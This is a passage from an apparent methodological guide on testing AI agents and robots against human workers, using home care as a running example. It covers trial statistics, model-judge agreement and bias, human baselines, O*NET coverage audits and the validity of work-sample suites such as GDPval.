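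Matching simulated and real tasks properly takes a lot of effort. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds simulated scenes from videos of real robots, and a full check would have required rebuilding those scenes with the same objects, textures and camera positions. The paper does this for only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on a real robot, and a third failed in both. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence that results would match on other tasks.

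A designer can use simulation to find clearly bad policies and to see which changes in a kitchen cause trouble. Before recommending one of two similar policies for work with clients, the designer should test both on a real robot.

### Separating the robot's limits from the AI's

If a robot drops an egg, the AI policy controlling it may have made a mistake, or the gripper may be unsuited to handling eggs. To find out, the tester can have a person operate the same robot remotely. RoboDojo's operators completed every task on the real robots, so the robots were physically capable of all of them, and the failures under AI control must come mainly from the AI. In simulation, the operators failed about a quarter of the time and completed only 64% of the precision tasks. It is unclear how many of these failures were due to the simulated physics, the virtual reality controls or the difficulty of the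 tasks.

An operator who can see the kitchen has an advantage over a policy that has only the robot's cameras. The tester can separate this effect by adding another condition. Here are invented results for the client's breakfast:

| Who makes breakfast | Success |
|---|---|
| An aide with her own hands | 98% |
| An operator standing in the kitchen | 80% |
| An operator who sees only the robot's camera images | 65% |
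| The policy, with the same images | 15% |

The robot's body and controls account for 18 of the points lost, the cameras for 15 and the AI for 50. A better gripper could help, but a better policy would help more. If the last two rows were 20% and 15%, the agency should spend its money on the cameras first.

The operators should be experts, because a beginner's mistakes would look like limits of the robot. RoboDojo used operators who had more than 1,000 hours of experience in simulation or 1,500 hours on real robots, and who had helped record the training data. Operators should also work under the same time limit as the policy.

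A person operating a robot remotely can show that a task is possible, but their failure doesn't prove that it is impossible. The person may find the controls awkward, while a program can repeat a movement very precisely. The controller that GPT-6 Astra used in the BEHAVIOR Challenge came within 0.83 mm of its targets when nothing was in the way.

An AI can also fail at a task that the robot is physically able to do. In a RoboWorld test, GPT-6 Astra tried for more than four hours to hold a towel with both grippers. Another agent, which could read the simulator's data, suggested folding it in stages with one gripper while the table supported the rest. About 40 minutes later, the towel was folded. An experienced operator would probably have shown within a few minutes that the robot could do this.

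For tasks that depend on touch, the tester should also ask the operators what information they were missing. If an operator can't tell whether the client's bath water is too hot, a better policy won't help until the robot has a temperature sensor.

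## Scoring the tasks and comparing agents with people

Two agents that both score 80% on a suite of social, creative, perceptual or physical tasks can differ a lot in usefulness. One may have been lucky, and the score doesn't show whether a working aide would have got 60% or 95%.

### Partial credit and full success

Suppose Agent A completes 80% of every task, while Agent B fully completes 80% of its tasks and achieves nothing on the rest. With partial credit, both average 80%. If only full success counts, Agent A gets 0% and Agent B still gets 80%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge averages partial credit, so a score of 0.39 doesn't mean a robot completed 39% of its tasks.

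Agent A cooks the client's egg and toast every morning but never brings the water, so someone has to finish the job every day. Agent B serves a complete breakfast on four mornings out of five, so the home care agency needs a person on only one morning in five, provided it finds out in time which morning that is. If Agent B doesn't report its failures, someone has to check every visit, and much of its advantage disappears.

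The value of unfinished work also depends on the task. Folding 80% of the laundry saves most of the labor, but an agent that stops 80% of the way through bathing a client may leave them in the tub.

Partial credit is most useful when agents rarely succeed. In RoboDojo's real-robot tests, Chen and colleagues gave the policy X-VLA 37 points out of 100 for standing bottles upright, although it never completed the task in ten trials. It got 53 points for stacking bowls, which it completed five times. Readers who have both the score and the completion count can tell that X-VLA sometimes finished stacking the bowls but only made partial progress with the bottles.

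Two agents with the same rate of full success can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Agent B might always succeed on the same 80% of tasks, so the agency can give it only those. Agent C might have an 80% chance on every task, so the agency never knows when it will fail. Running each task three times shows the difference, because Agent B succeeds in all three runs on 80% of tasks and Agent C on only about 51% (0.8³). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability has improved less than their accuracy, with moderate gains on one benchmark and hardly any on another.

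### How many trials a comparison needs

A robot that makes breakfast successfully in 7 of 10 trials has a success rate of 70%, but a robot whose true rate is 50% could easily do as well by luck. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For k successes in n trials, with p = k / n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z² / (2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / (4n²))] / (1 + z² / n).

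*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training robots, lists the intervals for every possible result in ten trials. Here are four of them, and one for a hundred trials:

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

Ten trials are therefore enough to tell a very poor robot from an excellent one, but not to rank two similar ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 70% and 50%, a tester needs about 93 trials per robot. For rates of 70% and 60%, the tester needs about 356. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences of less than 10 percentage points, but 100 trials are usually too few to do so on a single task.

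Published rankings often rest on less evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a success rate. Even RoboDojo's 180 real-world trials per policy don't clearly separate the top two policies. π0.5 succeeded 23 times and InternVLA-A1 13 times, so their confidence intervals, 9% to 18% and 4% to 12%, overlap.

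Testing both robots on the same starting layouts makes it easier to tell whether one is better, because the tester can ignore layouts on which both succeed or both fail. Suppose the first robot succeeds on 70 of 100 layouts and the second on 60. If each robot had been tested on a different set of layouts, the difference could easily be luck. But if the layouts were the same, and the first robot alone succeeded on 15 of them and the second alone on 5, equally good robots would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

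A tester can also run fewer trials by stopping early when the difference is large. This requires a statistical test designed for early stopping, because repeating an ordinary test after every trial makes the tester more likely to find a difference that isn't real. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a suitable test that reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

Negotiators have the same problem, although their scores are points instead of successes. The interval for an average is roughly

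average ± 1.96 × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If s is 25 points, ten conversations give an interval of about ±15.5 points and a hundred give about ±5. An agent that averages 72 over ten conversations may be no better than one that averages 64. Repeating one task has limits, however. A hundred conversations with the same simulated daughter show how well an agent handles that daughter, so it is usually better to spend the extra conversations on different families.

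### Testing a grader

These intervals don't account for grading errors. When the grader is a language model, the tester should first have two people independently score a sample of attempts to see how closely they agree, and then compare the model's scores with each person's.

Suppose two raters read 100 conversations from the bathing task and decide whether the agent treated the client with respect:

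| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 70 | 10 |
| Rater 1: no | 6 | 14 |

They agree on 84 conversations, but as with the judges of the Remote Labor Index, much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critique of agreement statistics, gives the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_c is the agreement expected by chance. Rater 1 says yes 80% of the time and Rater 2 says yes 76% of the time, so

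p_c = 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.656, and κ = (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Now add a lenient model judge that says yes to 90 of the conversations:

| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 84% | 66% | 0.53 |
| Model judge and Rater 1 | 84% | 74% | 0.38 |
| Model judge and Rater 2 | 80% | 71% | 0.32 |

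The model isn't ready to replace a human rater here. It agrees with Rater 1 as often as Rater 2 does, but it approves 13 of the 20 conversations that Rater 1 found disrespectful. Kappa is fairly low even between the human raters, so the designer should probably define "respect" more precisely before attributing the disagreement to the model.

Model judges can do much better when the criteria are specific. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a suite on designing software specifications, two people checked 852 criteria. They agreed with each other 89.6% of the time (κ = 0.75), and a single model judgment agreed with a person 89.9% of the time (κ = 0.74).

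With three or more raters, the tester can use the procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one rater at a time and tests whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. If the model passes against at least half of the raters, it may replace them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure for projects where different people rate different items, and finds that about 100 items are often enough.

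### Known biases of model judges

Agreement on a sample can still hide systematic errors. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. Many changed their preference when the two answers swapped places, and they were even more likely to favor a longer answer with the same meaning. They also tended to score their own answers higher. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

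It is less clear that judges specifically favor their own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model. All five favored model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models' extra preference for their own text was only 1.9 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 4.6). Treating all 21,828 choices as independent would have made this preference look highly significant. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current judges may differ.

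Model judges' shared bias toward model-written text is a serious problem when comparing agents with people. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare anonymous literature reviews by people and AI systems. The researchers ranked the human drafts first of ten sources, but a model judge ranked them eighth. A second model judge wouldn't necessarily have revealed the error, because two model judges agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while the main judge agreed with the researchers only 61% of the time. Giving the judge relevant examples of the researchers' decisions raised the correlation between its ranking and theirs from 0.47 to almost 0.8.

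The brief for the activity plans already limits their length. The tester should also include plans written by aides in the sample used to check the judge, and show the judge every pair of plans in both orders. If the judge prefers a different plan when the order is reversed, the pair should count as a tie.

### What a human baseline depends on

A human baseline is the score of people who attempt the same tasks under stated conditions, and those conditions can determine whether an agent outscores people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

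The designer of a baseline has at least five choices to make:

| Choice | Likely effect on the human score | For the morning visit |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experienced people score higher | Working home health aides |
| Training | Practice with the equipment saves time | A few practice tasks first |
| Pay | A flat fee per task encourages rushing | An aide's hourly wage, plus a bonus for good work |
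| Time | A short limit lowers accuracy | The time a real visit allows |
| Tools | Awkward tools slow people down, and good ones help | Whatever aides use at work |

The size of an AI's lead over people can depend on which people it is compared with. In a block-pushing test in *RL-100* (2025), a robot completed 20 trials in the time an expert operator took to complete 17 and a novice took to complete 13. A tester who reports only the novice would show a lead more than twice as large as the robot's lead over the expert.

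The tools people use can affect the comparison even more. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), two people did tasks from O*NET by hand and through a remotely controlled robot. Carrying a tool to a bin took an average of 4 seconds by hand and 72 through the robot, and painting a sheet of paper took 47 and 149. A policy that carried the tool in 60 seconds would be faster than people operating the same robot, but would take 15 times as long as a worker doing it by hand. Comparing the policy with operators helps a robot developer, but an employer needs to know how it compares with workers. The operator with virtual reality experience was faster with the robot than the novice, but one person of each kind is weak evidence about training in general.

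Missing tools may explain an odd result in HumanVQA. The published human score on V*, a suite about small details in large images, is 98.95%, but HumanVQA's participants got at most 60.6% right, even though they had only two answers to choose from. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see.

Pay probably matters most in online studies, where people can finish sooner by guessing. Kang and colleagues excluded one participant who had simply clicked through the questions. A bonus for correct answers would discourage guessing, but it could make people more careful than they are at work.

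Many designers don't report these choices. Of the 101 benchmark papers that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that human baselines should be statistically robust. If ten aides attempt a task once each and seven succeed, the human score has the same interval as the robot's, 40% to 89%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report any important differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and give another point of comparison. For questions about images, Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first,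 setting no time limit, letting people zoom in where details matter, and using the same answer options and scoring for people and models.

In HumanVQA, every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong under the best conditions, so even a good human baseline isn't an upper limit on performance.

### One average or a profile

An average over different skills depends on how much weight each skill gets. RoboDojo gives its five groups of simulated tasks equal weight, so that large groups don't dominate. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA averages 13.1 this way and Spatial Forcing 12.4, but if every task counted equally, both would score 12.9. The lead comes from the memory tasks, where Hy-Embodied scored 13.4 and Spatial Forcing 5.4. These are six of the 42 tasks but get a fifth of the weight. Neither weighting is wrong, but for someone who needs a robot to insert plugs, the precision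 score is more useful, and Spatial Forcing is ahead on it.

The problem is worse when the skills have less in common. Here are invented success rates for two agents that both average 60%:

| Skill group | Agent D, easier tasks | Agent D, harder tasks | Agent E, easier tasks | Agent E, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 95% | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| Creative | 90% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Perceptual | 70% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
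| Physical | 30% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

Agent D could help an agency talk to families and plan activities, but it would be nearly useless in the kitchen. Agent E can do simple work of every kind but shouldn't handle anything difficult alone. The average doesn't show these differences, and Agent D's tact in conversation doesn't make up for its poor performance at preparing the client's breakfast.

The designer should sort the tasks by difficulty before testing any agents, for example by how many aides complete them. Otherwise the "harder" tasks may just be the ones the agent failed. A profile needs more trials than an average. If the suite's 22 physical tasks split evenly between two cells, each cell contains only 11 tasks, so a single attempt at each task would leave a very wide interval.

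### Measuring autonomy by the number of steps

Wang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its complexity, which is the number of meaningful steps it involves. A program groups an agent's clicks and other small actions into these steps, such as "change the title font". The researchers prefer this measure to the time people need, which also depends on those people's skill.

An agent's autonomy level is then

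Autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H,

where SR(k) is the success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the success rate the user requires. Wang and colleagues also want statistical confidence that the agent meets the threshold. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at each level:

| Steps | Success rate | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 92% |
| 2 | 93% | 86% |
| 3 | 89% | 81% |
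| 4 | 83% | 74% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% |
| 6 | 52% | 42% |

If the agency requires 80%, the agent's autonomy level is 4 by the success rate alone, but 3 if the whole interval must be above the threshold. At 90%, the levels are 2 and 1. A level is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. The designer should require success at all lower levels, because the formula would otherwise give level 6 to an agent that fails at 4 and 5 but happens to do well at 6.

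The measure assumes that tasks with more steps are more complex and that tasks with the same number of steps are about equally complex. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions of tasks from neighboring levels. The model judged the task with more steps to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. This is reasonable support, but it shows only how complex the tasks looked to the model, not how often agents failed at them.

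Step counts also leave out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the situation changes along the way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do, and say both are hard to estimate from task descriptions. Both matter a great deal in care work. An agent might settle the bathing schedule in only three steps, by asking the client, asking the daughter and proposing a plan. Setting the breakfast table might take six, yet most people would find it much easier. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that agents had trouble coordinating with others, particularly on the simpler tasks. For social tasks, a designer should probably measure difficulty by the human success rate and report the number of steps next to it.

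## Measuring how much of real work a suite covers

An audit compares the 100 finished tasks for aides, electricians and event planners with a list of what those workers do, to measure how much of their jobs the suite represents. Designers need the audit even if they weighted the suite by employment, because weighting only sets the number of tasks per skill. Tasks change while people build them, and some end up testing something simpler than planned.

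The usual measure is coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that at least one of the suite's tasks involves. Wang and colleagues calculated it for their 43 benchmarks, and a designer can repeat the procedure with O*NET's data and a language model.

### The audit step by step

The first step is to build two trees. The domain tree divides work into 23 job families, such as healthcare support, and then into occupations and their tasks. The skill tree groups work by activity, regardless of occupation. Its four main branches (information input, interacting with others, mental processes and work output) split into nine groups and then into O*NET's 41 work activities. A path runs from the root of a tree to the end of one branch. One path in the skill tree goes through "interacting with others" and "communicating and interacting" to "resolving conflicts and negotiating with others".

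Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5 to label each task with every path it involved, based on the task's instruction and a list of all the paths. They found that 32.6% of tasks involved four or more activities. Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so they drew small batches from each benchmark until new batches hardly raised the benchmark's coverage. This reduced 72,342 tasks to 10,288.

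Coverage is then

C = number of different paths the tasks touch / number of paths in the tree.

A suite that touches 19 of the 41 activities has a skill coverage of 19 / 41, or 46.3%.

In the last step, two people reviewed the paths for 90 tasks and marked each set as correct, wrong, missing a path or containing an extra one. Agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The paper's appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreement was 92% and 93%.

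Either result suggests the mapping is decent on average. But 90 tasks is about two per benchmark, too few to confirm the coverage of any one suite. The students also graded the model's answers instead of doing their own mapping, which probably made them more likely to agree. For a new suite, people should map a sample before they see the model's answers.

### What the 43 benchmarks cover

The counts below are worked out from the published percentages:

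| Suite | Tasks examined | Job families (of 23) | Work activities (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 (30.4%) | 23 (56.1%) |
| SOTOPIA | 300 | 9 (39.1%) | 19 (46.3%) |
| FieldWorkArena | 300 | 8 (34.8%) | 10 (24.4%) |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 50 | 9 (39.1%) | 22.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 (21.7%) | 7 (17.1%) |

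BEHAVIOR-1K has no count in the last column because 22.2% doesn't match any whole number of activities out of 41. That percentage does match two of the nine groups one level up, so it probably isn't comparable with the other figures. The Remote Labor Index scores low partly because the audit included only nine of its 240 projects.

The domain figures seem to count a whole job family as covered if the suite has at least one task from it. If so, one task about an accountant's work counts as covering all of business and finance, and ten families had no task.

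Computing and mathematics may be even more overrepresented among the tasks than Wang and colleagues' employment figure of 7.6% suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives the field 3.4% of employment, compared with 5.1% for healthcare support, which includes home health aides. Wang and colleagues don't explain their higher figure, but they also estimated digital work, and the figure may refer only to that.

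The difficulty of testing physical work explains only part of this. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%.

The activities "getting information" and "working with computers" get the most attention. Wang and colleagues stress that these make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by importance. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the average across the 41 activities is 2.4%. The shortage of tasks that involve interacting with others is more serious.

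Wang and colleagues looked for more physical benchmarks but included only two, because many robotics benchmarks test single movements such as grasping, or show the goal as a picture, which makes them hard to match to O*NET. Counting both as physical overstates the amount of physical work covered, because one of them, FieldWorkArena, mostly tests perception.

### How coverage can mislead

A path counts as covered if the suite has at least one task for it. A suite with 991 calendar tasks and one task for each of nine other activities therefore has the same coverage as a suite with 100 tasks for each of the ten. For this reason, the designer should also publish the number of tasks per path.

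Mistakes in the mapping also tend to raise coverage. Suppose a suite of 300 tasks really touches 10 of the 41 activities, and the model adds one false activity, chosen at random, to 5% of the tasks. Those 15 mistakes would add nearly 10 activities on average:

31 × (1 − (40/41)^15) ≈ 9.6.

Coverage would rise from 24% to about 48%, even though 95% of the tasks had no false activity. Real mistakes are less random, so the effect is probably smaller, but someone should still check every path that only one or two tasks cover.

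A harder problem is that many O*NET activities don't specify whether the work is digital or physical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives digital benchmarks broad skill coverage even where the physical side of an activity is underrepresented. Their procedure gives the model only the instruction, so the model would assign the same paths to "Make the client a boiled egg and toast" whether the agent has to control a robot or write a recipe.

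To guide the choice of AI models at a bank, Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned by hand 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found at least one benchmark for 24 of them. The other 17 are mostly physical and managerial, including general physical activities, operating vehicles, and resolving conflicts.

One of the 24, "Assisting and Caring for Others", has 21 benchmarks. Nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Others include TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a translation test, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. HealthBench, which scores answers to questions about health, is the closest to care work, but an agent could do well on all 21 benchmarks without physically helping anyone.

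Hudson calls the mapping an unvalidated candidate, and it was never meant for judging care work. Measured coverage also depends heavily on the auditor. Wang and colleagues found 35 of the 41 activities in 43 benchmarks, while Hudson found 24 in ten times as many benchmarks. Some of the difference comes from the benchmarks, since Hudson's catalogue doesn't include SOTOPIA, but some probably comes from different ideas of what counts as a match. Coverage figures from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same mapping rules.

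A suite can even cover 100% of a taxonomy. For *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) wrote 263 text prompts that cover all 35 skills on O*NET's skills list, which is separate from its work activities. The skills include equipment maintenance and "operation and control". Jadhav and Danve say that the prompts don't capture physical, embodied or real-time execution, and that a high score for operation and control reflects an ability to discuss the skill, not to run a machine.

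Their scoring also weakens the results, because a program gave points for length, structure and words that suggest reasoning, without checking facts. The four models averaged 53.2 out of 100 on easy prompts and 61.0 on hard ones. Jadhav and Danve attribute this difference to the longer answers that hard prompts produce. The suite therefore includes prompts for every skill, but its scores are weak evidence of how well the models perform any of them.

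A coverage figure also depends on which work is in the denominator. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that its tasks represent skills behind 71.9% of the daily tasks in the occupations it considered. But those were occupations that use computers, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of work such as bathing a client.

A high score can also hide low coverage. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) sensibly reports both. For survey researchers, AI scored 0.93 on 13 test items, but those items involved only one of the job's 11 relevant activities. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that AI can do 93% of the job.

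### Nominal and performed coverage of the morning visit

One remedy is to measure coverage in two ways. Nominal coverage counts every activity that a task involves. Performed coverage counts only the activities that the agent has to do as the worker does, whether by looking, speaking, writing or handling something.

The table below shows both counts for the morning visit, using ten of the 41 activities and O*NET OnLine's importance ratings for aides. It assumes the agent negotiates the bathing schedule by text with simulated partners, writes the activity plan, studies photographs of the room, and makes breakfast and folds laundry in a simulator.

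| Branch | Activity (importance) | Task that touches it | Performed as in the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information input | Getting information (85) | Bathing schedule | No, the answers arrive as text |
| | Identifying objects, actions and events (77) | Changes in the room | Yes, by sight |
| Interacting with others | Assisting and caring for others (94) | Breakfast | No, the client is simulated |
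| | Establishing and maintaining relationships (71) | None | No |
| | Resolving conflicts and negotiating (55) | Bathing schedule | No, nobody speaks or is in the room |
| Mental processes | Organizing, planning and prioritizing work (67) | Activity plan | Yes |
| | Thinking creatively (64) | Activity plan | Yes |
| Work output | Documenting and recording information (80) | Changes in the room | Yes, in the visit note |
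| | Handling and moving objects (75) | Breakfast and laundry | No, the objects are simulated |
| | General physical activities (59) | Breakfast and laundry | No, the body is simulated |

Nominal coverage is 9 / 10, or 90%. Performed coverage is 4 / 10, or 40%.

Changing how the tasks are carried out leaves the first figure alone but moves the second:

| Version of the four tasks | Nominal | Performed |
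|---|---|---|
| Everything in writing, including the room and breakfast | 90% | 30% |
| Photographs and a simulated robot | 90% | 40% |
| Photographs and a real robot in a test kitchen | 90% | 60% |
| The same, with actors who talk to the robot in person | 90% | 80% |

An auditor who reported only nominal coverage would give the designer no reason to pay for the robot or the actors. The last two activities, caring for others and maintaining relationships, would require a real client and repeated visits. Caring for others is also the most important activity in the job.

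The second count takes more judgment than the first. A reader could argue that choosing from photographs someone else took isn't really how an aide looks around a room, or that a good simulator deserves half a point. Two people should fill in the last column separately, and the designer should publish the column so that readers can apply a stricter or looser rule.

The answers also depend on the job. An event planner negotiates with many suppliers by e-mail, so a typed negotiation could count as performed for the planner but not for the aide. The designer of the suite for three jobs would so have to fill in the column once for each job.

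An agent with low performed coverage can still be useful for the job, as the example of the sensor on the walking frame showed. But a task that counts as performed may be a simplified version of the work. Wang and colleagues distinguish whether a task is relevant to a kind of work from whether it represents the scope, context and complexity of that work. They add on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that some benchmark tasks resemble real jobs only on the surface. Writing a visit note about one moved walking frame is documentation, but it is much easier than writing one about a client whose condition has been slowly getting worse.

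### How much work needs a body

A suite with no robots, real or simulated, has a limit on its performed coverage, which can be roughly estimated from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). The paper examines which tasks an AI model could learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices and is rewarded for good results. As a first step, a language model judged from O*NET's task statements whether each task could be done mainly by digital means or needed a physical body. It judged that 43.9% of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores needed a physical body.

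Two other models gave 42.8% and 43.5%, and any two of the three models agreed on at least 93.6% of tasks. The estimate therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of model, although people might judge differently which tasks pass. In 47 occupations, including dishwashers and housekeeping cleaners, no task passed.

By this estimate, a suite without robots could have agents perform at most 56.1% of these tasks. The figure counts every O*NET task once, however many people do it and however long it takes, so it isn't a share of working hours. It also doesn't rule out AI learning the other 43.9%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink excluded robotics because they were studying training in software.

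The limit is probably much lower for home health aides. Of the 17 tasks that O*NET lists for them, keeping records would clearly pass the test. Entertaining patients and giving emotional support might pass if a phone call is good enough. Bathing, dressing and feeding someone would fail. A text-only suite for this job could still involve most of the activities in the skill tree, so its designer should state next to the coverage figure that the suite doesn't test hands-on care.

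## Testing whether scores reflect performance on the job

A suite can cover every part of a job and still rank agents in the wrong order. To find out whether its scores predict performance in clients' homes, evaluators have to compare them with results at work. Psychologists have long done this with tests for job applicants, and their methods are a good starting point for AI.

### How psychologists validate a test for people

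The work begins with a job analysis. A psychologist observes and interviews workers, then lists what they do, how often they do it and how much a mistake would matter. Experienced workers next rate how relevant each proposed test task is to the job. In a method that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, each rater calls a task essential, useful or unnecessary. The content validity ratio is

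CVR = (e − N / 2) / (N / 2),

where e is the number of raters who chose "essential" and N is the number of raters. If nine of ten choose it, the ratio is (9 − 5) / 5 = 0.8. If five do, it is 0.

These ratings show that a test resembles the job, but not that high scorers do the job better. The psychologist checks this by correlating test scores with a measure of performance, usually supervisors' ratings. The psychologist can test applicants and wait to see how well those hired perform, or test current employees, which is quicker.

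If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of those hired hardly vary, and the correlation between scores and job performance comes out too low. Researchers correct for this, but have often corrected too much. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier reviews had applied large corrections to studies of current employees, which make up about 80% of the research and usually need little correction. Their revised estimates of how well tests predict job performance are lower for many kinds of test. Tests built around a specific job still predict performance better, on average, than tests of general abilities or personality.

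### What work-sample tests predict

A work-sample test has applicants perform selected tasks from the job under standard conditions. An aide might help a volunteer out of a bathtub while an examiner scores each step. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), the reasoning is that the test is itself a sample of the performance it is meant to predict. Task suites for AI agents use the same reasoning.

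*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) found an average correlation of 0.26 between work-sample scores and job performance, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliability in supervisors' ratings of performance. An often-cited 1984 review had reported 0.54.

A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and two workers are picked at random, the one with the higher score is also the better worker about 61% of the time.

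Roth and colleagues excluded studies in which the person rating job performance had also scored the test or supervised it. Six results with this kind of problem had an average correlation of 0.69 between test scores and job ratings. Anyone who validates a suite should therefore keep the scores from the people who judge the work.

An agency can't use the figure of 0.33 to judge how far to trust an agent's score. Work samples can be short because people share so many abilities that the test doesn't cover. An applicant who gets the volunteer safely out of the tub can almost certainly also recognize the client next week and notice a smell of gas, so nobody tests those things. An agent might do the tub task perfectly and be unable to recognize the client or notice the gas.

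Practice also affects people and agents differently. A person who practices for a bathing test usually gets better at bathing, but an agent trained on conversations with the suite's simulated daughter may only get better at dealing with her.

The human correlation between scores and job performance also describes differences among many individual workers. A thousand copies of one model behave much like one worker, so an agency that compares five agents has only five data points, however many visits the agents make.

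### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's suite of office work, takes its tasks from practicing professionals. The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital.

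The suite has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. The task writers had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, and they based each task on work they had done. Other professionals rated the tasks for difficulty, representativeness and quality. Each task went through at least three human reviews. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

In GDPval's blind comparisons, professionals from the same occupation judge the work after seeing the request and reference files. In the original study, each model attempted 220 tasks three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself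 by name and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

| Source | Best model's wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| Original study, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Conference poster, 2026 | About 74% |
| GPT-5.5 announcement | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

The poster is by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), and the last row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes newer models, but compares them with each other instead of with professionals. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 Elo points. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, so by the usual Elo formula Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it. The second and third models were within ten points of first place and the margins of error were about 26 points, so there was no clear winner.

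GDPval has better content validity than most suites, at least for the work it covers. But it excludes manual work, communication between people, and tasks that require proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its 44 occupations include registered nurses and social workers, but it tests only the work they do at a computer. It omits aides, electricians and event planners.

The models also get one attempt and receive the full context, whereas a worker often has to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models performed worse with less context. They also used the test results to estimate how much time and money professionals could save by trying a model first and redoing the work themselves when it failed. Nobody checked whether the agents that won more comparisons were also more useful to an employer.

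### Experts who rate AI on tasks from licensing exams

Asking experts whether AI could do a job would take much less work than building the tasks and running them. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a 2022 trial of this approach, which used 13 tasks from German and US vocational exams, covering six occupations that included nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. Twelve computer scientists rated how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that AI could carry out each task.

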